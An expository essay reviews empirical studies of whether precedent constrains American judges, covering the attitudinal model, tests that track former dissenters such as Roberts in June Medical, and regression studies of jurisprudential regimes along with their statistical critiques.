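# Does precedent make judicial decisions predictable? The empirical evidence

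## Precedent, predictability and the dispute over how judges decide

A precedent is an earlier court decision that judges and lawyers expect later courts to follow in similar cases. The doctrine that courts should stand by their past decisions is called stare decisis, and American courts inherited it from the English common law. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) quotes at length Karl Llewellyn's explanation of why the practice persists. Llewellyn, the foremost academic among the legal realists (lawyers of the early twentieth century who doubted that rules alone settle cases), listed laziness about reworking a solved problem, the time that routine saves, the restraint it places on arbitrary or inexperienced judges, the social value of predictability, and a nearly universal sense that people in like circumstances should be treated alike.

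Of the items on that list, predictability matters most to people outside the courts. A business that can foresee a ruling can plan around it, and two litigants who foresee the same result have little reason to pay lawyers to reach it. Llewellyn did not assume that decided cases make rulings predictable. In 1931 he hoped that counting reported decisions in bulk would yield "lines of prediction more sure" than close reading of a few, but admitted that he knew of no published results. By the time *The New Legal Realism* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) quoted that admission, political scientists, economists and law professors had published many.

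### The federal courts and the reach of precedent

Most of that work concerns the United States federal courts, which have three levels. The lowest level consists of 94 district courts, according to the judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, and trials take place there. The losing side can generally appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals. Twelve of them each cover a region called a circuit, and the thirteenth hears cases on particular subjects, such as patents, from the whole country. The courts of appeals hear no witnesses; they review whether the trial was fair and whether the judge applied the right law correctly. A panel of three judges hears each appeal first, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Courts* page, and circuits have from six to 29 judges. Six judges can form 20 different panels and 29 can form 3,654, so who hears an appeal is largely a matter of chance. The highest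 court is the Supreme Court, whose nine justices choose most of their cases and need four votes to take one.

The number of cases falls sharply at each higher level of the federal courts. In the year to September 2025, litigants filed 303,563 civil cases in the district courts and 41,824 appeals in the regional courts of appeals, according to the Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). The Supreme Court received 3,856 filings in its 2024 term and heard argument in 73 cases.

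Vertical precedent, the decisions of a higher court, binds lower courts without exception. A district judge in Texas must apply what the court of appeals for the Fifth Circuit has held, and both must apply what the Supreme Court has held, whether or not they agree with it. Horizontal precedent, a court's own earlier decisions, binds less strictly. The Supreme Court can overrule one of its earlier decisions, declaring that it is no longer law. *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (Murrill 2018), a Congressional Research Service report, lists reasons the Court may want to do so: faulty reasoning, an unworkable standard, an abandoned doctrine or an outdated assumption about the facts. Horizontal precedent is weakest in constitutional cases, where Congress cannot correct the Court's interpretation by passing a statute. Hoyer (2026) argues that the justices do not even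 agree on the legal source of precedent's authority.

Precedent formally binds the Supreme Court less than it binds lower courts, yet researchers have studied the Supreme Court most closely. A finding that precedent has little effect on the Court's decisions is therefore poor evidence of how much precedent affects district courts.

### Three accounts of what moves a vote

Lawyers' own account of judging is the legal model, which holds that texts, precedents and accepted methods of legal reasoning shape how judges vote. *The Strategic Analysis of Judicial Behavior*, by Epstein and Weinshall, distinguishes a strong version, in which judges find the meaning of legal rules by politically neutral methods, from a weaker one, in which law only restrains judges from acting on their own preferences. In 1998 Harry Edwards, then chief judge of the D.C. Circuit (the federal appeals court in Washington),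 defended something close to the strong version against scholars who had found party differences on his court. In an essay excerpted in the coursebook chapter *The Identity of the Judge*, he wrote that appellate judging is "fundamentally a principled practice". If the legal model is right, a change in the governing precedent should change votes, including those of judges who dislike the new rule.

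Many political scientists have preferred a rival theory, the attitudinal model, which Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth set out in a 1993 book and defended in a 2002 sequel. It holds that Supreme Court justices vote according to their policy preferences. The facts of a case place it somewhere on a line between liberal and conservative. For police searches, a warrantless search of a bedroom might lie near one end and a search of an abandoned car near the other. Each justice has a point of indifference on that line and votes to uphold searches on one side of it and against those on the other. In this model, precedents supply the language of opinions but do not affect votes. The model applies in full only to the justices, because no other American judges meet all of its conditions. Lee Epstein, introducing a 2003 symposium on the sequel in the newsletter *Law and Courts*, explained that judges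 vote their sincere views if they face no electorate, want no higher office, and sit on a court of last resort that controls its own agenda.

The central evidence is a correlation between justices' ideology and their votes. Segal and Spaeth scored each justice's ideology from newspaper editorials about the nominee, then compared the scores with the share of liberal votes the justice later cast in civil liberties cases from 1953 to 1999. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Howard Gillman, one of the critics in the symposium, objected that they had picked the cases most likely to divide ideologues. Segal and Spaeth reran the comparison on all the Court's cases since 1953 and got 0.757.

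That answers the complaint about selection, at least for the overall correlation, but it does not resolve the question of precedent. Herbert Kritzer, another of the critics, explained that the law in a case is the same for all nine justices who hear it, so it cannot by itself account for their differences in that case. It could still explain much else about their votes. If a precedent lowered every justice's share of liberal votes by ten points, their order and the distances between them would stay the same, and so would the correlation with ideology.

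The two camps also disagree about what it would mean for law to matter. Gillman thinks law is at work whenever a judge decides on a good-faith understanding of it, even one coloured by the judge's politics. Segal and Spaeth reply that a model defined this way explains nothing. They say legal factors need not determine decisions but must significantly influence them. Regier, in *Two Views of the Legal Cathedral*, objects that political scientists have tended to work with an idealized picture of judging as rigid adherence to fully determinate rules, which is easy to refute. His criticism of the literature has merit, but it still seems right to require that law make a measurable difference. Spaeth and Segal built a test on that requirement by tracking how justices who had dissented from a precedent voted in later cases.

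James Spriggs pointed out that the attitudinal model is much better at predicting which side wins than at predicting the rule the opinion lays down for later courts to follow. In Segal and Spaeth's own example, the Bakke case of 1978, a white applicant challenged a medical school's use of race in admissions. A justice could vote to admit him on the view that the school must ignore race altogether, or on the view that it may consider race but had designed its programme badly. Someone who knew the justices' politics might therefore have predicted the winner without knowing what rule would apply to later applicants.

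The strategic account, which Epstein and Knight (1998) applied to the Supreme Court in *The Choices Justices Make*, shares the attitudinal model's premise that judges pursue goals, but adds that they consider how others will respond. A judge who wants a certain result has to take into account colleagues whose votes she needs, a higher court that may reverse her, and politicians and the public. The same judge may therefore vote differently with different colleagues. In Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller's version, a judge can act as a "whistleblower". If two judges on a panel are tempted to ignore the governing doctrine, a third with opposite preferences can expose them to a higher court, and that threat leads them to follow the doctrine.

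On a strategic account, even a judge who cares nothing for precedent may have reason to follow it. In a later chapter, *Strategic Accounts of Judging*, Epstein and Knight describe stare decisis as a norm of legitimacy that governs relations between courts and the public, so a justice may follow a decision she thinks wrong because departing from it would damage the Court's legitimacy. They also retract the original book's treatment of policy as judges' paramount and even exclusive goal. Strategic obedience is hard to tell from sincere obedience, since both produce votes that track precedent. The two should produce different votes where nobody is likely to check whether a judge has followed precedent.

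A single account of how judges decide may not fit every court. Epstein and colleagues found that ideology influences decisions least in the district courts, more in the courts of appeals and most in the Supreme Court. They compare the court hierarchy to an organization whose lower ranks answer the simple questions and pass the difficult ones up.

### Influence, consistency and forecast accuracy

Arguments about whether precedent "works" often fail to distinguish three quantities. The influence of precedent is how much a precedent changes a decision from what the judge would have decided without it. Consistency is how often different decision-makers would decide the same case the same way. Forecast accuracy is the share of outcomes that someone predicts correctly beforehand, compared with a simple baseline.

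Four imaginary courts show how different following precedent can be from being predictable. Each has nine judges and hears disputes between workers and employers. In the first, all nine would favour employers if left alone, but they obey a clear precedent that requires a win for the worker in half the cases. The second has the same judges, just as loyal to precedent, but the evidence in every case is so finely balanced that each judge is equally likely to favour either side. In the third, five judges belong to a pro-employer party and four to a pro-worker party, and all vote the party line. In the fourth, nine like-minded judges favour employers and no precedent stops them.

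| Imaginary court | Outcomes that precedent changes | Chance that two of its judges agree | Outcomes a forecaster gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear precedent, obedient judges | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Same precedent, balanced evidence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Party-line voting, five to four | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| Like-minded judges, no precedent | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The 44 percent is the share of pairs in which both judges belong to the same party, 16 of the 36 pairs that nine judges make. The party-line court is perfectly forecastable, although precedent has no effect there and its judges disagree more often than not. In the court with balanced evidence, precedent changes half of the outcomes, but a forecaster does no better than chance. Precedent made that court harder to predict, because without it the employer would have won every time. Agreement and forecasts alone are not enough to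 tell the first court from the last. That requires an estimate of what the judges would have done without the precedent.

The political scientist Herman Pritchett, who pioneered the counting of judicial votes, tabulated how often each pair of justices agreed in the 89 divided cases of the Supreme Court's 1939 and 1940 terms. Justices Black and Douglas, both appointed by Franklin Roosevelt, agreed in every case, while Justice McReynolds agreed with each of them in 24 percent. *The Identity of the Judge* notes that justices who voted by tossing coins would agree about half the time, so these rates suggest a systematic cause, which Pritchett thought was ideology. Black and Douglas were like-minded, so their perfect agreement does not show that the law compelled their votes. Agreement rates also depend heavily on which cases are counted. In the 2005 to 2008 terms, Justices Thomas and Stevens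 agreed in 19 percent of divided cases but 53 percent of all cases.

Forecast accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Epstein and colleagues observe that most criminal appeals come from defendants and have so little merit that even liberal appeals judges usually vote to affirm. A forecaster who always guessed "affirmed" in these appeals would usually be right without knowing anything about the cases.

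### Which disputes reach judgment, and how researchers code them

Decided cases are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes. When precedent makes the result plain, both sides can usually see it, so they settle or never sue. The disputes that go to judgment are disproportionately those in which the facts or the law left each side some hope. Losers then choose which judgments to appeal, and the justices pick a few dozen of the remaining cases, mostly ones in which the law gives no clear answer. A researcher who reads only judgments will therefore tend to underestimate how much precedent settles, and the error grows with each level of appeal. The choice of sample can also change a study's findings. Rowland and Carp, whose study is described in *The Identity of the Judge*, examined 13,326 published civil rights and liberties decisions of the district courts from 1960 to 1976 and found that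 Democratic and Republican appointees diverged significantly after 1968. Ashenfelter, Eisenberg and Schwab examined the civil rights and prisoner cases of three districts in fiscal 1981, including settlements and unpublished rulings, and did not find that the appointing president's party predicted outcomes. The studies cover different years, so the comparison is not clean, but the results differ in the direction one would expect from selection.

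To count votes, researchers have to label them, usually as liberal or conservative according to the side that wins. A vote to uphold a criminal conviction counts as conservative, for example. Some cases are hard to label. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005) the Supreme Court upheld federal power to prohibit home-grown medical marijuana. A Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post, *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* (2011), compares two ways of coding the case. If Raich is about federal against state power, seven of the nine votes fit the attitudinal model; if it is about enforcing drug laws, seven of the nine arguably contradict it. The model gets all nine votes wrong in Bush v. Gore, which ended the Florida recount in 2000, if that decision is coded as an equal protection case. Spaeth, whose database most Supreme Court studies use, coded it as conservative. According to Gillman, Spaeth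 conceded at a 2003 panel that he had no rule for choosing between the legal issue and the identity of the winner. Segal and Spaeth answered that the coding was 98.6 percent reliable for the Warren Court, and that anyone who disliked a label could change it. High reliability shows that the labels can be reproduced, but not that they are the right ones, and different labels could change the results in the hard cases.

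Researchers also need to measure judges' ideology, and every available measure has a known defect. The most common measure is the party of the president who appointed the judge. Richard Revesz used it in a 1997 study of challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency in the D.C. Circuit. In one of his periods, Republican appointees voted against the agency in 44 percent of industry's challenges and Democratic appointees in 26 percent; when environmental groups sued, the figures were 32 and 61 percent. Only the gap in the environmental cases was statistically significant in that period. Party is an imprecise measure because presidents of the same party appoint judges with a range of views, and those views drift after appointment. Editorials about a nominee capture the nominee's initial reputation but miss the drift. Scores computed from judges' votes track it, but, as Epstein and Weinshall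 point out, using these scores means assuming that votes are mainly ideological, which is the point in dispute. A crude measure tends to understate the influence of ideology and overstate that of law, while a score built from votes errs in the opposite direction.

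## Following dissenting justices into later cases

Nobody observes how a judge would have voted without a precedent, but dissents come close to showing it. A justice who dissents when the Court sets a precedent has publicly stated how he would settle the question himself. If he votes the other way when the question returns, the precedent is a plausible reason. Segal and Spaeth (1996) built a test on this idea in *The influence of stare decisis*, and Spaeth and Segal (1999) applied it across the Court's whole history in *Majority Rule or Minority Will*.

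### How the test works

The researcher starts with a precedent that drew at least one dissent, then finds its progeny, the later cases that depend on it, and keeps those the Court heard while a dissenter was still sitting. In each case, the researcher reads the former dissenter's vote and any opinion explaining it, and codes the vote as following either the precedent or the earlier dissent. The share of votes that follow the precedent measures its influence. Much of the work is interpretive, since the researcher has to decide which later cases belong to a precedent and what its dissenters objected to. In the 2003 symposium, Segal and Spaeth described the book's evidence as almost entirely qualitative.

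In Miranda v. Arizona (1966), for example, the Court ruled five to four that police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Justices Clark, Harlan, Stewart and White dissented. Three years later, Orozco v. Texas concerned a man whom officers had questioned in his bedroom without warnings. Clark had retired by then. Harlan still disliked Miranda but wrote that he voted for the suspect "purely out of respect for stare decisis". White dissented again, and Stewart joined him. Under the test, their votes would count as one for the precedent and two for the earlier dissent.

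Chief Justice Warren, who wrote the Miranda opinion, also voted for the suspect in Orozco. His vote fits the precedent and his own view of police questioning equally well, so it doesn't show which one moved him. In the symposium, Segal and Spaeth made the same point about any new legal test that the Court adopts. A justice who already favoured the test should give it the same weight before and after the decision. If an opponent begins to apply it, the decision has probably changed his behaviour.

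Restricting the test to dissenters makes it persuasive, but it also means the result covers only them. The test leaves out justices who supported the precedent and those who joined the Court afterwards. For an old precedent, the later arrivals may be most of the bench.

### What the count showed

Justices who had dissented in landmark cases followed the precedent in later, related cases only 12 percent of the time, according to Bartels (2009) in *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*. Spaeth and Segal concluded that precedent hardly ever influences justices. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubted that stare decisis has much force at the Court, partly because of such voting studies and the habit of "persistent dissent". Edmundson examines his argument in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*.

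Spaeth and Segal did find that precedent had some low-level influence in the least salient cases, those that attract the least attention. That is roughly what one would expect if judges follow precedent to save effort. Lindquist and Cross note in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory* (2005) that, on this account, the practice suits judges well because they can quickly decide matters they care little about and keep their energy for the rest. Precedent would then have the least influence on the questions the public most wants settled.

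The 12 percent figure applies only to dissenting justices, not to the Court as a whole. Suppose seven justices set a precedent and the two dissenters never accept it. As long as the seven stay and keep their views, every later case follows the precedent, seven to two. The dissenters are also very easy to predict, since guessing that each would repeat his dissent would have been right about 88 percent of the time in the landmark cases. Their resistance begins to affect outcomes when members of the old majority leave. Chief Justice Roberts was a past dissenter in that position in 2020.

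### Roberts and the two abortion cases

In Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt (2016) the Court struck down two Texas requirements for abortion providers. One obliged doctors to hold admitting privileges (the right to admit patients) at a hospital within 30 miles. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, told courts to weigh the burden such a law places on access to abortion against its medical benefits. Roberts, Thomas and Alito dissented. Justice Kennedy, who had been in the majority, had retired by the time of June Medical Services v. Russo (2020), in which the Court struck down an almost identical Louisiana admitting-privileges law by five votes to four.

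| Justices | 2016 | 2020 | What the test makes of the 2020 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breyer, Ginsburg, Kagan, Sotomayor | Against the Texas law | Against the Louisiana law | Excluded: preference and precedent point the same way |
| Roberts | Dissented | Against the Louisiana law | Follows the precedent |
| Thomas, Alito | Dissented | Dissented | Follows the earlier dissent |
| Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Not on the Court | Dissented | Excluded: no earlier vote |

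Only three of the nine votes are informative, and one of those three follows the precedent. Roberts's vote is about as clear an example of precedent's influence as the test could detect. He wrote that he still thought the 2016 decision was wrong, but that stare decisis required him to treat like cases alike. His vote also decided the case, since Louisiana would have won if he had repeated his dissent.

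He did not accept the whole precedent, however. In his separate opinion he rejected the weighing of burdens against benefits and asked only whether the law put a substantial obstacle in the way of women seeking abortions. Louisiana's law failed on that ground because it burdened access as severely as the Texas law had. He therefore followed the 2016 result but discarded the balancing test that lower courts were supposed to apply in later cases. A tally of votes would correctly count this as following the precedent, but it would not show that he discarded part of the opinion.

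The omission was serious for predicting the next ruling. No opinion in June Medical had five votes, so lower courts would usually look to the narrowest opinion that supported the result. The federal appeals courts for the Sixth and Eighth Circuits decided that Roberts's opinion was the narrowest and stopped weighing benefits, while the Seventh Circuit held that the 2016 test still applied. Spriggs's complaint that votes on who wins don't show which rule a justice supports applies to studies of dissenters' later votes as much as to the attitudinal model.

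The example also shows a weakness in inferring a justice's views from a dissent. The dissent that Roberts joined in 2016 rested largely on procedure. The dissenters thought the clinics could not sue again because they had already challenged the Texas law and lost. A coder who counted the dissent as a vote for such restrictions would be guessing. Roberts removed the doubt by stating his view in 2020, but few former dissenters do so.

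### Whether a dissent reveals a lasting preference

The test assumes that a justice's preferences have not changed since he dissented. *Do Political Preferences Change?* (Epstein, Hoekstra, Segal and Spaeth 1998) examined 16 long-serving justices and found that many of them had changed over their careers. If a dissenter has come to agree with the precedent on its merits, his vote is wrongly counted as an effect of stare decisis, which could make the 12 percent too high. If he came to agree because he spent ten years living with the precedent, it is hard to say whether that counts as influence.

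In Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), Justice O'Connor voted to preserve the core of the abortion right in Roe v. Wade. The political scientist Ronald Kahn took her vote as respect for precedent, while Segal and Spaeth argued that she simply held a more moderate position on abortion than the justices who wanted to overturn Roe. Her vote fits both readings, but the standard adopted in Casey favours Segal and Spaeth's. The Court replaced part of Roe with a test of whether a law places an undue burden on women, which O'Connor had already urged in dissent nine years earlier.

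Justices also change their votes for reasons that have little to do with the law or their own convictions. Meinke and Scott, in *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change*, examined search-and-seizure votes since 1961 and votes in the cases that followed Miranda. They argue that a new colleague changes how the remaining justices decide to vote, so those justices switch more often in the term after a replacement. Their results support the idea that colleagues matter. Some votes that a coder would attribute to precedent, or to persistent dissent, may owe more to a recent change in the Court's membership.

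### Whether the test assumes mechanical judging

Gillman, the legal scholar Barry Friedman and others have complained that Spaeth and Segal hold justices to an outdated picture of law, in which precedent determines the answer and a faithful judge applies it automatically. Bartels, who summarizes this criticism, adds that the Court's doctrines often provide a framework for deciding a case without determining the result.

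Segal and Spaeth's reply that law need only influence votes, not determine them, is a fair defense of their overall standard, since a score of 12 percent is low whether one hoped for 100 or 50. The reply is weaker on the coding of single votes, because the coder still has to know what following the precedent would have meant in the later case. In Orozco, Harlan thought Miranda plainly covered a man in police custody in his own bedroom, while White thought the majority was wrongly extending a rule for police stations. Under the test, White's vote counts as following his old dissent, though he might have voted the same way had he accepted Miranda and read it narrowly.

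If many former dissenters distinguish precedents in good faith, the count understates their respect for precedent. But a justice who disliked a precedent from the start has a strong motive to find that it does not apply, so it would be naive to take every such distinction at face value. Segal and Spaeth say they are agnostic about whether justices deceive themselves in this way, and the vote alone does not show whether they do. Comparing former dissenters with justices who supported the precedent might help. If the supporters also divide over whether it covers the new facts, the case was probably open, and the dissenter's vote is weak evidence of defiance.

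### Which justices and which cases the count favours

Brenner and Stier (1996), in *Retesting Segal and Spaeth's stare decisis model*, repeated the test on justices at the centre of the Court and found them more willing to follow precedent, as one would expect, since a justice with mild views gives up much less by deferring than a committed opponent does. Centrist justices also have disproportionate influence because they tend to decide close cases.

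Counting votes instead of justices creates a related problem, because a justice who keeps dissenting on the same question is counted many times. After the Court upheld the death penalty in 1976, for example, Justices Brennan and Marshall restated their view that it was always unconstitutional in case after case until they retired. If nine of ten dissenters each faced one later case and followed the precedent, while the tenth faced 66 and dissented in all of them, only 9 of the 75 votes, or 12 percent, would follow the precedent, although nine of the ten justices did. The real data are surely less extreme, but a pooled percentage depends on how often each question returns to the Court as well as on how justices treat precedent.

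How often a question comes back also depends on how the justices view the precedent. Kritzer pointed out in the symposium that the Court rarely revisits an issue in the same form, and that when it does so directly, the precedent is usually at risk. Justices who are content with a precedent have little reason to vote to hear a case that would reopen it. Many disputes in which a former dissenter would have applied the settled rule therefore never reach the Court, or the Court resolves them in a brief unsigned order. The later cases that the test can use are disproportionately those in which at least one justice hoped for a different answer.

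Donald Songer and Stefanie Lindquist replied to the test in 1996 with *Not the Whole Story*, and Lindquist continued the argument in the symposium. She and David Klein had studied cases that the Supreme Court took because federal appeals courts disagreed with one another. Most of the conservative justices voted markedly more liberally in these cases than in others, and the lower courts' reasoning appeared to affect many justices' votes. Lindquist concluded that ideology matters more in some kinds of case than in others. Segal and Spaeth agreed that this approach was productive, but said that non-legal factors might explain the exceptions just as well and that their own model had the advantage of simplicity.

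### Looking for precedent outside the vote

Knight and Epstein (1996), in *The Norm of Stare Decisis*, object to using votes as the evidence. In their account, a justice who wants to establish a rule knows that others expect the Court to respect precedent, and he moves his position just far enough to satisfy them. He may still vote for the side he preferred, so the test would show no influence even though precedent had changed the rule he was willing to endorse. Knight and Epstein examined lawyers' briefs, the justices' conference discussions, their published opinions, and how often the Court altered its precedents. They concluded that the evidence fits a norm of respecting precedent that shapes decisions.

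Frequent citation is weak support for that conclusion. Segal and Spaeth agree that judges cite precedent for virtually every decision, but they regard the citations as after-the-fact explanations. The conference discussions are better evidence because they are held in private, where a justice who thought precedent was only for show would have less reason to invoke it. Even there, a justice may appeal to precedent to win over a colleague.

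*The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent*, by Spriggs and Thomas Hansford, examined how majority opinions in the 1991 and 1995 terms treated the Court's precedents. The Court was more likely to treat a precedent favourably if it was ideologically close to the current justices, if it was legally relevant, and if earlier opinions had treated it favourably. Relevance and earlier negative treatment both mattered for strongly negative treatment. Spriggs and Hansford read this as evidence against the attitudinal model, since past treatment should not matter to justices who consult only their preferences. The inference is reasonable, but a well-reasoned or useful precedent would attract favourable treatment early and late, even if the early opinions did not cause the later ones.

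Lindquist and Cross compared ordinary cases in four federal appeals courts from 1984 to 1988 with "cases of first impression", in which the judges acknowledged that no precedent bound them. Ideology had a larger effect on votes in cases of first impression, as one would expect if precedent restrains judges in ordinary cases. The comparison includes every judge, not only dissenters, but questions that no court has answered may be more divisive to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Appeals court judges also answer to a higher court, so the result does not contradict the finding about the justices.

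### Moderates on the Roberts Court

Spaeth and Segal found traces of precedent's influence in the least salient cases. The conference paper *Moderate Behavior on the Roberts Court* suggests nearly the opposite for moderate justices, who may care more about following precedent than their ideological colleagues do when the media are watching a case closely. It proposes to test this on closely divided cases of high and low salience. The reasoning resembles Epstein and Knight's point about legitimacy, since a reversal that nobody notices does the Court's reputation little harm.

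Roberts's vote in June Medical fits that expectation, and perhaps O'Connor's in Casey does too. But both votes are famous partly because they surprised people, and a fair test would have to include the prominent cases in which a moderate did not defer to precedent. Roberts's deference also did not protect the precedent for long. Ginsburg died three months after June Medical, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022), five justices overruled Roe. Kiel's *Good for This Day and This Day Only* recounts that they concluded the benefits of stare decisis were not enough to save it. Roberts voted to uphold the Mississippi law but not to overrule Roe, and this time the other five did not need his vote.

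## Testing whether a landmark decision changed how justices weigh case facts

In many landmark decisions, the Court mostly sets out which facts later judges should consider and how much weight to give them, and leaves the next result open. Counting how former dissenters vote doesn't capture this kind of influence, because it treats a precedent as something a justice either follows or rejects. In *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making*, Richards and Kritzer (2002) argued that if law affects the justices, it does so by shaping which facts they consider and how they weigh them. They call a precedent that does this, or a group of related ones, a jurisprudential regime.

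Richards and Kritzer did not expect precedent to dictate results at the Supreme Court, which mostly takes cases that the law leaves open. But a researcher can still check whether justices give particular facts a different weight after a landmark decision. If the decision established a new regime, a fact that hardly mattered before should matter afterwards, even to justices whose politics have not changed.

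### The free-speech rulings of 1972

Richards and Kritzer used two decisions that the Court issued together in 1972 as their landmark. In Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley, the Court struck down a city ban on picketing near schools because it exempted labour pickets, and so depended on the subject of the protest. In Grayned v. City of Rockford, the Court upheld a ban on noise that disrupts a school in session, which applied to demonstrators regardless of their message. The two rulings distinguish content-based regulations, which target what someone says, from content-neutral ones, which limit only the time, place or manner of speech.

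A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny and survives if it is substantially related to an important interest. The Court applies the least scrutiny, close to rational basis review, to two other groups of cases. The first involves speech that has traditionally had less protection, such as obscenity and advertising. In the second, the government has not really restricted speech. In Regan v. Taxation With Representation (1983), for example, the Internal Revenue Service had only refused a tax exemption to a group that lobbied Congress.

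The data were nearly 5,000 votes from 570 cases decided between 1953 and 1998. For each vote, Richards and Kritzer recorded the justice's ideology, the category of the case, who was speaking, which level of government had acted and what it had done. They then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how much each of several factors raises or lowers the chance of one of two outcomes. In simplified form, the equation is

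log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ideology + c × content-based + d × less protected + e × no real restriction + other facts

where p is the chance that a justice votes for the speaker, and each category term equals 1 for a case of that type and 0 otherwise. Content-neutral cases are the baseline, so c measures how much better speakers do against content-based rules than against neutral ones. If the 1972 rulings created a regime, c, d and e should differ between the earlier and later votes. To check, Richards and Kritzer used the Chow test, which compares how well two sets of coefficients fit the votes with how well a single set fits them, and gives the probability of so large an improvement if nothing had really changed. They concluded that the justices took the regime seriously.

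Bartels later reanalysed the same votes with a more elaborate model, and his estimates show where the votes moved.

| Type of case | Cases before the rulings | Cases after | Chance of a vote for the speaker, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based rule | 164 | 162 | 69% | 63% |
| Content-neutral rule | 8 | 31 | 30% | 41% |
| Less protected speech | 53 | 132 | 62% | 45% |
| No real restriction | 5 | 15 | 15% | 31% |

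Speakers already did best against content-based rules before 1972, and the small drop afterwards could easily be chance. In these cases, the Court may have put into words a distinction it was already making. The clearest shift is in cases about less protected speech. Before 1972, speakers did far better in these cases than in content-neutral ones, but afterwards they did about equally well in both. However, the early content-neutral figure comes from only eight cases, too few for a reliable baseline.

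### The same test on religion cases

The First Amendment also forbids government to establish a religion. In Lemon v. Kurtzman (1971), the Court held that a law complies with this ban only if it has a secular purpose, neither advances nor inhibits religion as its main effect, and does not entangle government excessively with religion. Kritzer and Richards (2003), in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, compared votes before and after Lemon and found large changes. Support from historical practice multiplied the odds of a vote to allow the law by about 60 before the decision but only by 1.5 afterwards, an effect too small to distinguish from none. Government monitoring of the religious body raised the odds elevenfold before Lemon but cut them by more than half afterwards, as expected once entanglement counted against a law.

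New justices might explain a change in how the Court weighs case facts, so Kritzer and Richards repeated the analysis on the seven justices who served both before and after the decision. The overall difference remained highly significant. They also applied the method to police searches and, with Joseph Smith, to judicial review of federal agencies.

The early effects are exciting but suspiciously large. The estimates for the years before Lemon must separate the effects of six factors using only 123 votes from about 14 disputes. The early decisions include three challenges to Sunday closing laws, all of which the Court rejected on one day in 1961. A few such cases could produce a very large coefficient for historical practice.

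### Votes that come in bundles of nine

Lax and Rader's main objection in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010) is that the Chow test treats every vote as a separate piece of evidence. All nine justices hear the same arguments about the same facts, and a hopeless claim tends to lose all nine votes. Cases from the same term also share features, including who sat on the Court. If a researcher counts 123 votes as 123 independent observations when they are closer to 14, ordinary variation between cases will look like a change in the law.

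Treating the justices' votes in a case as independent can greatly overstate the evidence that a landmark ruling changed their decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Court decides four speech cases before the ruling and four after it, all unanimously, and speakers win one of the first four and three of the last four. Speakers then receive 9 of 36 votes before the ruling and 27 of 36 after it. A standard test that treats the 72 votes as independent gives a probability of about 2 in 100,000 that so large a gap would arise by chance. But if the eight case results are divided at random, four to each period, 34 of the 70 possible divisions produce a gap at least as large, a probability of nearly one half.

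In the randomization test that Lax and Rader recommend, the researcher shuffles cases between the periods before and after the landmark decision, keeping the votes in each case together. The researcher then refits the regression and records the Chow statistic, which measures the size of the break between the periods. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a break as large as the one in the actual data. With this test, Lax and Rader found little evidence that precedents affect voting.

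The objection to the original test is right and applies to all of the regime studies, but it does not show that the justices ignored the precedents. A test that counts cases has far fewer observations, so it can miss a real change, especially when one side of the comparison has only 14 disputes or eight content-neutral cases. Even if the test found a change, that would be weak evidence that a precedent caused it, because a Court that drifted gradually for political reasons would also vote differently in the two periods.

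Kritzer and Richards (2010), in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, replied that the Chow test was only one part of their work. They had also compared results using other dates for the break, and had required any change to fit what the landmark decision said. In two further areas of law, their preliminary tests had found statistically significant changes that did not fit the doctrine, so they did not count those changes as regimes. When they repeated the analysis and allowed for votes in the same case being related, it supported some but not all of their original results.

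Requiring that a change fit the doctrine is a safeguard. The reversal in the effect of government monitoring after Lemon is more convincing than a significant result alone, because the entanglement part of the Lemon test predicts its direction. But the two discarded areas are a problem for Kritzer and Richards. If the Chow test finds breaks where the law gives no reason for them, it may find breaks too easily, as Lax and Rader would expect.

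### How much room each standard leaves for ideology

Richards and Kritzer had asked how case facts change the chance of a vote for the speaker. Bartels asked how much the doctrine changes the influence of ideology, meaning how sharply liberal and conservative justices divide in each type of case. Strict scrutiny presumes that a regulation is invalid, and rational basis review presumes that it is valid. Bartels reasoned that if these presumptions restrain justices, ideology should matter little under both and most under intermediate scrutiny, which has no presumption. If the degree of constitutional protection restrains them instead, ideology should matter steadily less as scrutiny rises.

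Neither pattern fitted completely. The estimated weight of ideology in cases about content-based rules fell from 6.8 before 1972, when it was higher than for any other type of case, to 3.9 afterwards. After 1972 it was 6.6 for content-neutral rules, 5.6 for less protected speech and 6.5 for cases with no real restriction, and neither of the last two differed reliably from the figure for content-neutral rules. Only strict scrutiny seemed to restrain the justices. A presumption in the government's favour did not bring liberals and conservatives noticeably closer together.

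Bartels measured ideology with Martin-Quinn scores, which place the justices on a scale computed from their votes. In the 1994 term, Justices Kennedy and Breyer were a little over one point apart on it. Suppose the median justice is equally likely to vote either way in a case, and a colleague is half a point more conservative. The post-1972 estimates imply that the colleague will side with the speaker about 4 percent of the time if the rule is content-neutral and 12 percent if it is content-based. The second figure is three times the first, but a forecaster would still rely heavily on ideology. Conservatives actually vote for speakers more often than this in content-based cases, largely because the median justice already leans towards the speaker in those cases.

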